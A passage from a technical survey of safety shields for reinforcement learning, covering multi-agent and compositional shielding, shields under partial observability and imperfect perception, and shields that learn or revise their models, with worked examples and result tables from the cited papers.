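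Even there, the model of the car did not change. The researchers had set the bounds on disturbances and measurement errors from earlier recordings of the car, so a floor slippery enough to cause disturbances outside those bounds would have invalidated the guarantee. Changing a number in a simulation is easier than recomputing a table, but it cannot restore the guarantee if the shield detects wet rails when the train is already too close to stop on them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) allows for such uncertainty in advance by checking recovery against a range of motions predicted from data. Its guarantee holds with high probability, not absolutely.

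## 2021–2025: Several agents and states that cannot be observed

Most of the shields described so far protect a single agent that knows exactly which state it is in. The two-player game from 2017 also works for several agents, or for an agent that sees only part of the state, but either extension makes the game much larger.

With several agents, the shield has to check combinations of actions. Ten robots with five actions each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions. On a 10-by-10 grid, they also have 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ possible arrangements. A complete table records whether each joint action is allowed in each arrangement. At one bit per entry, it takes 1.2 megabytes for a single arrangement and about 10²⁶ bytes for all of them. Ten separate tables, each covering one robot's own positions and actions, would have only 5,000 entries in total, but they would omit the other robots' positions.

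An agent that can't observe its state needs an action that is safe in every state it might be in. The shield therefore has to check sets of states, and 20 states can form over a million sets.

### Dividing the map between shields

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compared one central shield with several smaller ones. The central shield receives all the agents' chosen actions. If the combination is unsafe, the shield makes it safe by changing as few agents' actions as possible. For example, if one robot tries to drive into another standing beside it in a corridor, the shield only has to stop the moving robot. On maps where each robot had five actions, the researchers could not compute a central shield for more than two robots.

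Their alternative, factored shielding, divides the map into blocks, such as squares of 3 by 3 cells, and computes a shield for each block in advance. Each shield supervises the robots in its block. To cross into another block, a robot needs permission from one shield to leave and from the other to join. Without both, it carries out a default action, such as staying where it is.

A shield's size depends on how many robots its block may hold. With at most two robots per block, a shield handles 25 combinations of ordinary moves, plus requests to join and leave. With nine robots in one block, it would have to handle almost two million combinations of moves.

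Factoring makes the shields less permissive at the borders. If two robots drive in a line and the front one is about to enter the next block, a central shield can let both move forward in the same step. With factored shields, the neighbouring shield might block the front robot, so the rear robot has to wait until the front one has left, which spreads the line out at every border.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues measured the effect with two robots on four maps. The table gives the average number of steps until both robots reached their targets:

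| Map | Fewest possible steps | No shield | Central shield | Factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 11.0 | 12.1 | 13.2 |
| MIT | 18 | 42.9 | 28.4 | 30.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 14.0 |

The central and factored shields both prevented every collision, while unshielded robots still collided occasionally on all four maps. Factored shields added 0.3 to 2 steps compared with the central shield. The paper describes the learned behaviour as similar in quality, but on the MIT map the average reward fell from 74 with the central shield to 38 with factored shields. Each extra step reduced the reward by only one point, so the extra steps alone don't explain the drop.

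Factored shields also worked in two navigation tasks with four agents, twice as many as the central shield could handle. Over 20,000 training episodes, unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other, while shielded agents never collided. In the second task, the unshielded agents earned higher rewards despite their collisions.

### Letting each agent rely on the others

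Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) point out in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that factoring saves little computation unless agents rarely meet. They also object that earlier multi-agent shields either require agents to communicate during operation or don't guarantee safety. Their method gives each agent its own shield and fixes each agent's responsibilities in advance.

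Their main example is a line of cars, numbered from the back. Each car measures its own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. Once a second, it chooses to speed up, slow down or keep its speed. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. The front car is part of the environment and drives at random.

A shield that considers only car 2's measurements can't guarantee the required gap to car 3. Car 2 can't prevent car 1 from hitting it from behind, and a crash brings car 2 to a standstill, after which it can't keep its distance from car 3. Human drivers assume that the driver behind will brake, and the method uses the same assumption. It first computes a shield that guarantees car 1 never hits car 2. The computation for car 2 can then leave out crashes from behind, the computation for car 3 can rely on the shields for cars 1 and 2, and so on up the line.

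Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. The fixed order matters because circular assumptions can be wrong. If the shields of two robots at a doorway could each assume that the other prevents collisions, both would let their robot drive through.

The researchers stopped computing a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. To shrink the problem, they lowered the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres, after which the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the gap limit back at 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds. All nine controlled cars in a line of ten can use copies of that shield because they have the same task, and so could a tenth controlled car.

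The second test was a chemical plant with ten connected tanks. Each tank's controller opens or closes three inlets, which gives eight combinations (Brorholt and colleagues count nine), so the plant has over a billion joint actions. Computing the separate shields took less than a second.

In exchange for this speed, the shields are less permissive. Under the plant's safety rule, no tank may overflow, but only the last two must never run dry. Controlling tank 9 alone can't guarantee that it never runs dry, because its outside supplier may deliver less than its customers take. The designers therefore required that no tank ever run dry, so the shields also block actions that would briefly but harmlessly empty an upstream tank.

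Separate shields also have to block some safe combinations of actions. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a free cell, and each can enter it or wait. A central shield blocks only the combination in which both enter and allows the other three. Separate shields that don't communicate have to forbid one of the robots from ever entering, which leaves two combinations.

Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that a central shield may permit more behaviour, but they don't measure how much their method loses, and their learning results give only a rough idea. In the line of ten cars, where larger gaps meant higher costs, shielded cars that chose at random had a cost of 71,871. Training the shielded cars one after another lowered this to 26,435. The best policy from an unshielded learning algorithm reached 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. The difference between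 the two trained results therefore reflects both the larger gaps needed to avoid crashes and any unnecessary caution in the shields.

A person still has to find suitable guarantees, which Brorholt and colleagues call "an art". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates part of this work. Its algorithm searches for sets of local obligations that together imply the overall safety rule, and the learning program then chooses among the sets found. The method also doesn't require the agents to be arranged in a fixed order.

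### Keeping track of every possible state

Each car in the line can measure only part of the overall state. Its shield treats a set of measurements as safe only if every state that fits them is safe. This rule uses only the current measurements, but an agent can often rule out some of these states from its past actions and observations.

Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built a shield that does this. It keeps a set B of all the states the agent might be in, called the belief support. After action a and observation z, the new set is

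B′ = all states that can follow a state in B under action a and can produce observation z

For example, in the corridor with cells A, B and C and a pit at the end, A and B are safe when only C is slippery. Suppose a robot without sensors starts in either A or B. Moving right is safe from A but not from B, so the shield blocks it. Moving left leads to A from both cells, so after that move the set of cells it could be in shrinks to A, and the shield allows the robot to move right.

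When a robot can't tell which of several states it is in, allowing only the actions that are safe in all of them is not always enough, because there may be no such action. One state may be safe only if the robot moves left, and another only if it moves right. The shield has to keep the robot from becoming uncertain between two such states, so the algorithm solves the game over sets of states instead of single states.

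A model with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, and in the worst case every algorithm takes exponential time. Carr and colleagues avoid examining each set separately by using a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Their shields took at most a few minutes to compute on small grids.

The shield needs a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but it doesn't need their probabilities. A transition adds the same state to the set of states the system might be in whether its probability is 1% or 99%. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, its model can also include transitions that never occur in reality.

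Carr and colleagues also wanted the agent to be able to reach its goal with probability one. This requires an exact list of possible transitions, because a listed transition that can't actually happen might be the only route to the goal. The shield blocks actions that lead to dead ends, but it doesn't choose the route. If the agent keeps trying all the allowed actions, it is certain to reach the goal eventually, though there is no limit on how long this may take.

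As in the original game, a shield that ignores probabilities can be too strict. In one test, the agent had to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. The shield blocked actions that very rarely led to a collision, and it hardly improved learning.

The researchers tested six environments of this kind, with 5,000 episodes in each and at most one safety violation per episode. In two of the tests, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either at once or by applying it less and less often. The average numbers of violations were:

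| | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

When the shield was removed gradually, the agent learned most of what it had enforced. In the snake experiments, agents trained with a shield had played worse without it, even when they were penalized for blocked actions. The few remaining violations may be acceptable where mistakes are only inconvenient, but without the shield there is no guarantee that the agent will act safely.

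### Splitting up a problem with hidden states

Dividing the map can also make hidden states easier to handle. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split grids into quadrants and computed a shield for each. Each quadrant includes the cells just across its border, where its shield stops applying. If the goal lies in another quadrant, the local shield uses the border cells on the way there as its goal. When the agent might be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow.

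The following table compares the time needed to compute one shield for the whole model with the total time for all the parts. The researchers stopped any computation that exceeded 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

| Environment | States in the whole model | Whole model | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| Obstacle, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
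| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | stopped | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | stopped | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Evade, 16 × 16 | not available | stopped | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | stopped | 4,601 s |

Splitting the model doubled the computation time on the smallest grid but made the computation 4 to 11 times faster on the larger grids where both methods finished.

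The number of states is a poor guide to the difficulty. The computation timed out on the Obstacle model, which has 401 states, but took 25 minutes on the Evade model, which has 10,368. In Obstacle, the agent can detect only whether its current cell is a trap, the exit or neither. Most cells therefore look identical, and the shield probably has to cover many more sets of possible positions.

The published state counts don't support Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's claim that their method handles environments "two orders of magnitude larger" than earlier ones. The largest increase within one environment is about fivefold, from 9,690 to 49,235 states in Intercept, although the count for the largest Evade grid is missing.

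Agents with either kind of shield never broke the safety rule. During training, agents with the split shield reached their goal in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for the single shield, but after training both succeeded in 95%. The safety proof for the combined shield covers only actions that all the local shields allow, and it doesn't show that such an action always exists. The researchers chose the divisions by hand, and suggest that an algorithm could instead look for regions with few connections between them.

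### Estimating the state from a camera

Both methods need a list of the observations that each state can produce. Nobody can write such a list for a camera, because the same position on a taxiway can produce countless different images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses a neural network to estimate the state and a statistical method, conformal prediction, to allow for the network's mistakes.

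The network scores each possible state. The designer runs it on calibration images whose true states are known and, in the standard method, chooses a threshold that the true state's score reaches in about 95% of the images. For each new image, the network returns every state whose score reaches the threshold instead of only its best guess. It may return one state for a clear image and several for a blurred one. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough in all the returned states.

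With the threshold chosen this way, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the designer accepts, such as 0.05. This holds only if the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images. A shield changes which actions the agent takes, and therefore which images it sees. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration images with the shield in place and repeating the procedure, but leave this for future work. They have therefore not proved how likely an allowed action is to be safe, or bounded the risk of a whole run.

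Errors can also accumulate. If the set at each step has a 95% chance of containing the true state and the errors are independent, 79% of 30-step runs will have at least one set that misses it. With 99.5% coverage, 14% of runs will. A miss doesn't necessarily cause an accident, because the chosen action may still be safe in the true state.

For agents with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues do prove a limit. If the shield allows only actions whose lowest achievable risk is at most λ, and always leaves at least one action, then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most

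1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this limit is 96%, so it says little about long runs unless λ is very small.

The test used a simulated wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorted the robot's distance from the line into five classes and its direction into three, which gives 15 states. A table with an entry for every set of states the network might return would need 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 entries. Doubling the states to 30 would raise this to over a billion.

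The shield can avoid this growth by computing the allowed actions for a set of possible states only when that set occurs. It looks up each state in an ordinary table with 15 rows and keeps the actions allowed in all of them. But the table assumes perfect perception, so the shield doesn't prevent the agent from reaching a set whose states have no safe action in common, where it can get stuck with no allowed action.

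The researchers used model checking to find how often this happened in runs of up to 30 steps, with a model of the network's measured errors. Compared with a shield that used only the network's best guess, the new shield generally lowered the probability of leaving the taxiway or turning too far. With 95% coverage, it also made the agent more likely to complete its run. With 99% or 99.5%, the sets became larger, and the agent got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than with the best-guess shield. The experiments did not include a fallback action for when the agent got stuck, such as stopping or alerting a human operator.

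## 2020–2026: Shields that learn or revise their model

A probabilistic shield requires the probability of each event, such as a gust pushing a drone off course. Jansen and colleagues estimated the behaviour of Pac-Man's ghosts by counting their moves, but their shield treated the estimates as exact and never revised them. Later researchers calculated how wrong such estimates could be and built shields that account for this error. Some of these shields also recompute which actions they permit as more data arrive.

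### Early shields with learned models

*Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger, Bloem and colleagues, 2020) rebuilds a shield at regular intervals while it supervises the traffic lights at a junction. The shield's model counts the cars waiting on each road, up to a cut-off. With a cut-off of ten, queues of 10 and 15 cars are the same state. A monitor records how the queues change. At each rebuild, a program updates the model's probabilities, raises the cut-off if longer queues have appeared, and computes a new shield. If an accident on the highway sends traffic through the town, the model gradually adjusts to the heavier traffic.

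The designer must still specify the possible changes, because the program learns only their probabilities. The shield minimises a long-run average cost that combines a measure of traffic flow with a penalty for overruling the controller, but it does not keep the risk of an accident below a limit. It is optimal only for the current probability estimates and makes no allowance for errors in them.

Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, built a shield without a prior model. Their program stores everything the learner has tried as a tree of action sequences. It then uses a technique called automata learning to merge points in the tree from which the same actions seem to lead to the same results. For example, a robot in a corridor reaches the same cell by moving "right, right" or "right, left, right, right". These sequences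 end at separate points in the tree until the program merges them. After that, if a move following one sequence drops the robot into a pit, the shield also blocks that move following the other.

The standard algorithm merges two situations unless the data show that they differ. Early in training, when data are scarce, this made many safe actions look unsafe. Waga and colleagues therefore merged situations only if a long matching sequence supported the merge, and they allowed every action the learner had not yet tried. Their shield significantly reduced harmful events during training, but it can't prevent the accidents from which it learns what is dangerous.

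*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two other early approaches. Tappler and colleagues (2022) also used automata learning, in repeated rounds. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) trained a model that represents the environment in compressed form, and their shield estimated risk by simulating possible futures in it. Such a model can handle environments that nobody could describe by hand, but errors in its predictions may be hard to bound.

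*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) states that shields with learned models typically regain strong guarantees only once the model is accurate enough. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that these shields generally lack guarantees when data is finite.

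### From counts to intervals

An interval MDP can provide such a guarantee. It gives each transition a lower and an upper bound on its probability instead of a single value. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Galesloot and colleagues, builds one from a fixed, recorded dataset. The designer has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities.

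The program first counts how often each action was taken in each state and what happened next. It then puts a margin on either side of each estimated probability, using Hoeffding's inequality:

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

Here N is the number of times the action was taken in that state, and δ is the accepted chance that this interval misses the true probability. To make all the intervals correct together with 90% confidence, the program divides the 10% chance of error equally among the transitions, so with 1,000 transitions, each gets δ = 0.0001.

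Suppose that wind pushes the drone into a building on 5% of its flights north from cell 4A, and that the shield looks one step ahead with a risk limit of 10%:

| Flights north from 4A | Collisions | Interval for the risk | Verdict if the shield assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 0 to 27% | block |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0 to 12% | block |
| 10,000 | 500 | 2.8% to 7.2% | allow |

The true risk is below the limit throughout, but the shield needs almost 2,000 flights to establish this. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many observations, while using a larger model increases the number less. In the Pac-Man example, 738 observations were enough to estimate one probability to within five percentage points. Estimating 1,000 probabilities to within the same margin, with 90% confidence that all of them are right, takes 1,981 observations for each action.

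Galesloot and colleagues centre their intervals on estimates that start from the assumption that all possible outcomes are equally likely and move towards the observed frequencies as data accumulate. In their Pac-Man experiment, this has the same effect as adding nine imaginary observations of each outcome. With the same setting, a drone with two possible outcomes and 5 collisions in 100 flights would have an estimated collision probability of 11.9% instead of 5%. Hoeffding's inequality applies to intervals centred on the observed frequency, so it does not strictly justify the stated confidence when data are scarce.

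### Assuming the worst or the best

To compute an action's risk, the program has to choose one probability from each interval so that they add up to 1. Suppose an action has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability | Later risk |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 60% to 90% | 0 |
| Edge of a building | 10% to 30% | 50% |
| Collision | 5% to 20% | 100% |

To find the worst-case risk, the program makes the most dangerous outcomes as likely as the intervals permit. It assigns 20% to a collision, 20% to the edge and the remaining 60% to clear air, which gives a risk of 20% + 10% = 30%. To find the best-case risk, it makes clear air as likely as possible, at 85%, and assigns 10% to the edge and 5% to a collision, which gives a risk of 5% + 5% = 10%.

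If the limit is 20%, we can't tell from the data whether the action is safe enough. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same range and limit to distinguish two kinds of shield. A robust shield uses the upper figure, 30%, and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure, 10%, and allows it.

The program repeats this calculation backwards from the unsafe states, as for an ordinary MDP. The probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm already support it. The result is again a table of risks, so decisions take no longer than they would without the uncertainty. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every action that meets the limit in the worst case also meets it in reality.

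### Learning from recorded data

Galesloot and colleagues applied their robust shield to offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns only from recorded data. One established method improves an existing controller where there are enough data and copies it elsewhere, which is a problem if that controller is unsafe. Their version also uses the shield to remove the existing controller's unsafe actions and divide their probability equally among the allowed ones.

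The experiments used four problems with between 26 and about 118,000 states, and each experiment was run 1,000 times. When data were scarce, the shielded programs generally earned higher rewards, and the improvement was greater in the worst 1% of runs. In the largest problem, a maze with two ghosts, the ten worst shielded runs averaged a higher reward than the unshielded runs did overall, at every dataset size.

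With very little data, however, caution can prevent any progress. In a test that involved crossing slippery ice, the shielded agent avoided falling into holes but never reached the goal. With larger datasets, the intervals narrowed and more actions met the fixed limit, and in some tests the shielded version of the existing controller performed worse. Galesloot and colleagues had chosen limits that worked well for small datasets. They also judged safety mainly by whether the average reward was negative, but a positive average can include some accidents.

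### A budget for the whole run

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues limit the total risk of a run, which the offline shield does not do. They use a violation budget, which records how much risk is still allowed in the rest of the run. At every step, the controller chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if each state's budget is at least its lowest achievable risk and the average of the new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities in the intervals, is no higher than the current budget.

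Suppose the drone has a budget of 10% and considers flying to a calm cell. It has an 80% to 95% chance of arriving there and otherwise ends up in a gusty cell, where the lowest achievable risk is 30%. The gusty cell therefore needs a budget of 30%, which takes at most 0.2 × 30% = 6 percentage points of the drone's budget. The remaining 4 points let the drone continue with a budget of 5% if it reaches the calm cell, since 0.8 × 5% = 4%.

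Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any controller that follows these rules keeps the risk of the whole run within the limit, for all probabilities in the intervals. They also prove that for every controller that is safe under all those probabilities, the shield permits one that earns at least as much reward, or nearly as much if the program calculates the risks only approximately. This second result requires the shield's simplified model to keep enough detail to identify what actually happened.

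They calculate the intervals with the Clopper-Pearson method, which is much more precise than Hoeffding's inequality for rare events. If the drone has flown north 1,000 times without being blown off course, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7% on the risk, while Clopper-Pearson gives 1% at the same confidence.

Their method can also work without a list of possible transitions if the designer knows a minimum probability for any transition that exists. Without that minimum, no amount of data could rule out an event that has never occurred. If every transition has a probability of at least 5%, and an action has led to the same state 194 times in a row, the program can conclude at the confidence level used above that the action has no other outcome. With a minimum of 1%, it needs 986 identical results in a row.

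Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shields with a shield without intervals, which treats the observed frequencies as exact. They used two versions each of a media streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, and took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. The shield without intervals often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit when it had few or moderately many samples. The robust shields met the limit in every test where the researchers could build them. In one version of Pac-Man, the smallest datasets were too small to build one.

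Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A controller with a 1% risk of a violation per episode would complete all 45 episodes without one about 64% of the time, so the tests are large enough to detect large differences in safety but not small ones. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state, which isn't available for a real drone or car.

### Revising the shield during training

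In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues do without such a simulator. The agent always begins in the normal starting state, and the shield learns from what happens next. Again, the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent trains with Q-learning, usually for 1,000 episodes, and then the program recalculates the probabilities from all the data so far, computes a new shield and resumes training.

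Brorholt and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the probabilities. One gives a single value for each transition, and another gives Hoeffding intervals. The default method, called linearly updating intervals, starts with a wide interval and moves each bound towards the observed frequency:

new bound = (n × old bound + k) / (n + N)

Here k is the number of times the transition occurred in N attempts, and n is the weight of the starting interval. The weight is 10 if the data fit the current interval and 5 if they contradict it. If the starting interval for a drone's collision probability is 1% to 99% and the drone has 5 collisions in 100 flights, the new interval is 4.6% to 13.5%, narrower than Hoeffding's 0 to 27%.

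This method needs less data because it does not guarantee that the interval contains the true probability. After 50 collisions in 1,000 flights, it gives a range of about 5.0% to 5.9%. This range excludes 4.5%, even though a true probability of 4.5% would produce at least 50 collisions about a quarter of the time.

The researchers tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times:

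- In "aircraft", a plane has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random.
- In "antlion", an ant has to walk around a predator, and is more likely to slip towards it when it is close.
- In "sinkholes", an agent on slippery ground looks for the best of several goals while avoiding holes.
- In "crossroads", an agent chooses between a safe road and a risky but more rewarding one, and then follows it for 100 steps.
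- In "gravity", a spacecraft earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in.

The default shield was robust, with a 100-step horizon and a 5% risk limit. If no action met the limit, it allowed those within one percentage point of the safest. In most environments, agents behind this shield had about as many accidents during training as agents behind a shield that used the true probabilities. Unshielded agents were generally less safe, especially in "crossroads" and "gravity", even though they received penalties for accidents.

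However, the shield did not always keep the risk below 5%. In "aircraft", the final controllers were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The other plane's random movements take a lot of data to learn, so the shield usually found no action within the limit and fell back on the least risky actions.

### Why caution can keep a shield wrong

A robust shield blocks actions that the data have shown to be dangerous and actions about which it has too few data. Blocking under-sampled actions also prevents the shield from collecting data that could show they are safe. Suppose a drone has flown through a safe shortcut 20 times without an accident. With δ = 0.0001, the upper bound on the risk from Hoeffding's inequality is still 50%, so the shield blocks the shortcut. The drone can't fly through it again, so the shortcut remains blocked however long the drone trains elsewhere.

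This can even make a cautious shield less safe. In "aircraft", the agent found an imperfect route early and used it often, so that route's intervals became narrow. Safer alternatives still had wide intervals, so they looked worse. The robust shield therefore kept the agent on the imperfect route, while an optimistic one let it explore the others.

The method that gave single values was also too cautious in "antlion", where agents using it almost never left the area around the starting point. Each possible outcome had a starting weight of 10, so with no data the method estimated a 50% chance for each outcome of a two-outcome action. Leaving out the intervals therefore doesn't necessarily make a shield more permissive.

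Brorholt and colleagues addressed the problem by giving the agent a 5% chance at each step of choosing at random from all the actions, including those the shield blocked. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new once it had an acceptable route. This made little difference to the reward in some environments, but in "antlion" and "gravity" it kept the agent from finding better routes.

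The random choices also mean that the shield doesn't protect the agent at every step of training. In an episode of 100 steps, the agent has a 99.4% chance of making at least one random choice. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an optimistic shield and tightening it later, or choosing actions with little data more often. With either change, the agent would still have to risk taking an uncertain action to gather data about it, unless it has a simulator or earlier recordings.

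### How often to update

More frequent updates did not always help. The following table gives the final reward and the percentage of unsafe episodes:

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94 / 12.9% | 14.99 / 10.5% | 14.89 / 8.3% | 14.81 / 7.8% | 14.72 / 7.0% |
| Antlion | −10.74 / 9.7% | −10.46 / 11.0% | 5.27 / 4.5% | 6.17 / 3.7% | 6.06 / 4.0% |
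| Sinkholes | 78.71 / 5.4% | 84.78 / 4.1% | 57.05 / 3.6% | 54.40 / 3.6% | 57.93 / 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% | 5.12 / 0% |
| Gravity | −2.32 / 0% | 2.95 / 1.9% | 8.27 / 3.9% | 11.02 / 3.5% | 12.92 / 8.2% |

Longer intervals between updates made the agent safer in "aircraft" but raised both its reward and its risk in "gravity". In "antlion", updating every 250 or 500 episodes led to much lower rewards, possibly because the early updates relied on too little data and steered the agent away from useful routes. An update also changes which actions are available, so the agent has to adapt. In three environments, its reward dropped temporarily after an update.

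Repeated updates also complicate the guarantee. Even with Hoeffding intervals, each new model has a 10% chance of error. Over ten updates, these chances can add up to 100%, so the guarantee for one model does not establish that all ten shields are correct. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) acknowledge a similar gap in their method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. Their proof covers a safe set chosen before the calculation, using separate data for each step of the horizon. They describe repeated updates from the same data as a practical procedure that needs a further proof.

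### The effect of looking further ahead

Brorholt and colleagues also varied the horizon from 6 to 200 steps. The results for the two environments in which it mattered most were:

| Horizon | Crossroads: reward / unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward / unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 steps | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 steps | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 75 steps | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
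| 100 steps | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 steps | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

In "crossroads", the agent can choose a road only at the start. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let it take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes ended badly. A horizon of 100 steps covered the whole road, so the shield blocked the risky choice. The agent then took the safe road, had no accidents and earned a little over half as much reward.

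The results suggest that most of the danger lay more than 75 steps from the entrance, where the agent could no longer turn back. If the danger had been spread evenly along the road, a total risk of 40.1% over 100 steps would have meant about 0.5% per step, and a shield with a 5% limit would have blocked the road with a horizon of only 11 steps.

In "gravity", each increase in the horizon made the agent safer and reduced its reward. Results in the other environments changed much less. Episodes in "aircraft" last only 20 steps, so looking further ahead had no effect, and the share of unsafe episodes in "sinkholes" stayed between 3.3% and 3.9%. A useful horizon therefore depends on how early the agent must act to avoid an accident. The horizon's effect on computing time remains an open question, because the published comparisons cover only reward and safety.

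### Repairing a wrong assumption

All the interval methods revise probabilities, but sometimes an event occurs that the shield's rules treat as impossible. The 2017 shield based on two-player games then allows every action, while the method by Georgescu and colleagues rewrites the rules. It uses GR(1), a restricted form of linear temporal logic in which a specification requires the system to meet certain guarantees if the environment meets certain assumptions. The guarantees can include liveness properties, such as "high water is always eventually cleared".

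The main example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high but stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield has no valid action.

When a monitor detects such a violation, the system pauses and repairs the specification:

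1. A learning program weakens the assumptions just enough to fit what happened. In the mine, it drops the claim that high water and methane never coincide.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether a controller could still meet all the guarantees. Here it can't, and the tool returns a way for the environment to defeat any controller.
3. The learning program uses this counterexample to weaken the guarantees. The pump now has to run when the water is high and there is no methane.
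4. The tool computes a new shield, and the controller resumes.

The tool also exposes assumptions the designer has overlooked. If methane never cleared, the pump could never run and the water would never go down. To guarantee that the water goes down, the designer has to assume that methane is repeatedly absent for two steps in a row.

Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in an environment that obeyed the original assumptions and then tested them in one that did not. They used ten training runs for each learning method. The table gives the average reward in the changed mine and the success rate, meaning how often the controller satisfied the repaired rules:

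| Controller | Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, fixed shield that allows everything when stuck | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, shield that repairs its rules | −765 | 100% |

The repaired shield kept most of the learning agent's advantage over a fixed controller, although it replaced 19% of the agent's actions. Two learning methods that used safety costs instead of a shield obeyed the rules in training but obeyed them in only about 1% of tests in the changed mine.

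In *Seaquest*, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that oxygen must never run out, but dropped the requirement to reach divers at depths from which the submarine could no longer return safely. Every test run then satisfied the repaired rules. The average reward was 59, compared with 76 for a shield that used the correct oxygen model from the start. Each shield had only five training runs, so this difference could be due to chance.

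Even with a success rate of 100%, the system may no longer do everything its designer originally wanted, because the repair may have removed some of those requirements. The proof establishes only that the new rules fit the observed events and that some controller can satisfy them. An engineer can read the changes and judge whether they are acceptable, which is much harder with thousands of revised probabilities.

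The method requires someone to translate the environment into a finite set of true-or-false statements. Continuous motion is difficult to describe this way. Feng and colleagues handle it by refining numerical bounds inside a proof about the physical system. Georgescu and colleagues warn that repairs can become slow when specifications are large or violations are frequent. A mine pump may be able to wait for a new shield, but a car at speed would need a fallback action that remains safe without the assumption that just failed.

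## 2023–2026: Continuous states and numerical data

A table of verdicts can't have a row for every possible speed, distance or temperature. Formulas proved by hand and reachability checks run during operation both avoid this problem. To build shields automatically and in advance, researchers have tried two other approaches. One groups nearby values into cells and computes a verdict for each cell. The other states the safety rules as conditions on numbers and uses a solver to find a number that meets them.

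### One verdict for each cell

A grid with 100 cells per variable has 10,000 cells for two variables, a million for three, and a trillion for six. A shield that stores one bit per cell for each of two actions needs 250 gigabytes for a trillion cells. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 8 for three variables and by 64 for six.

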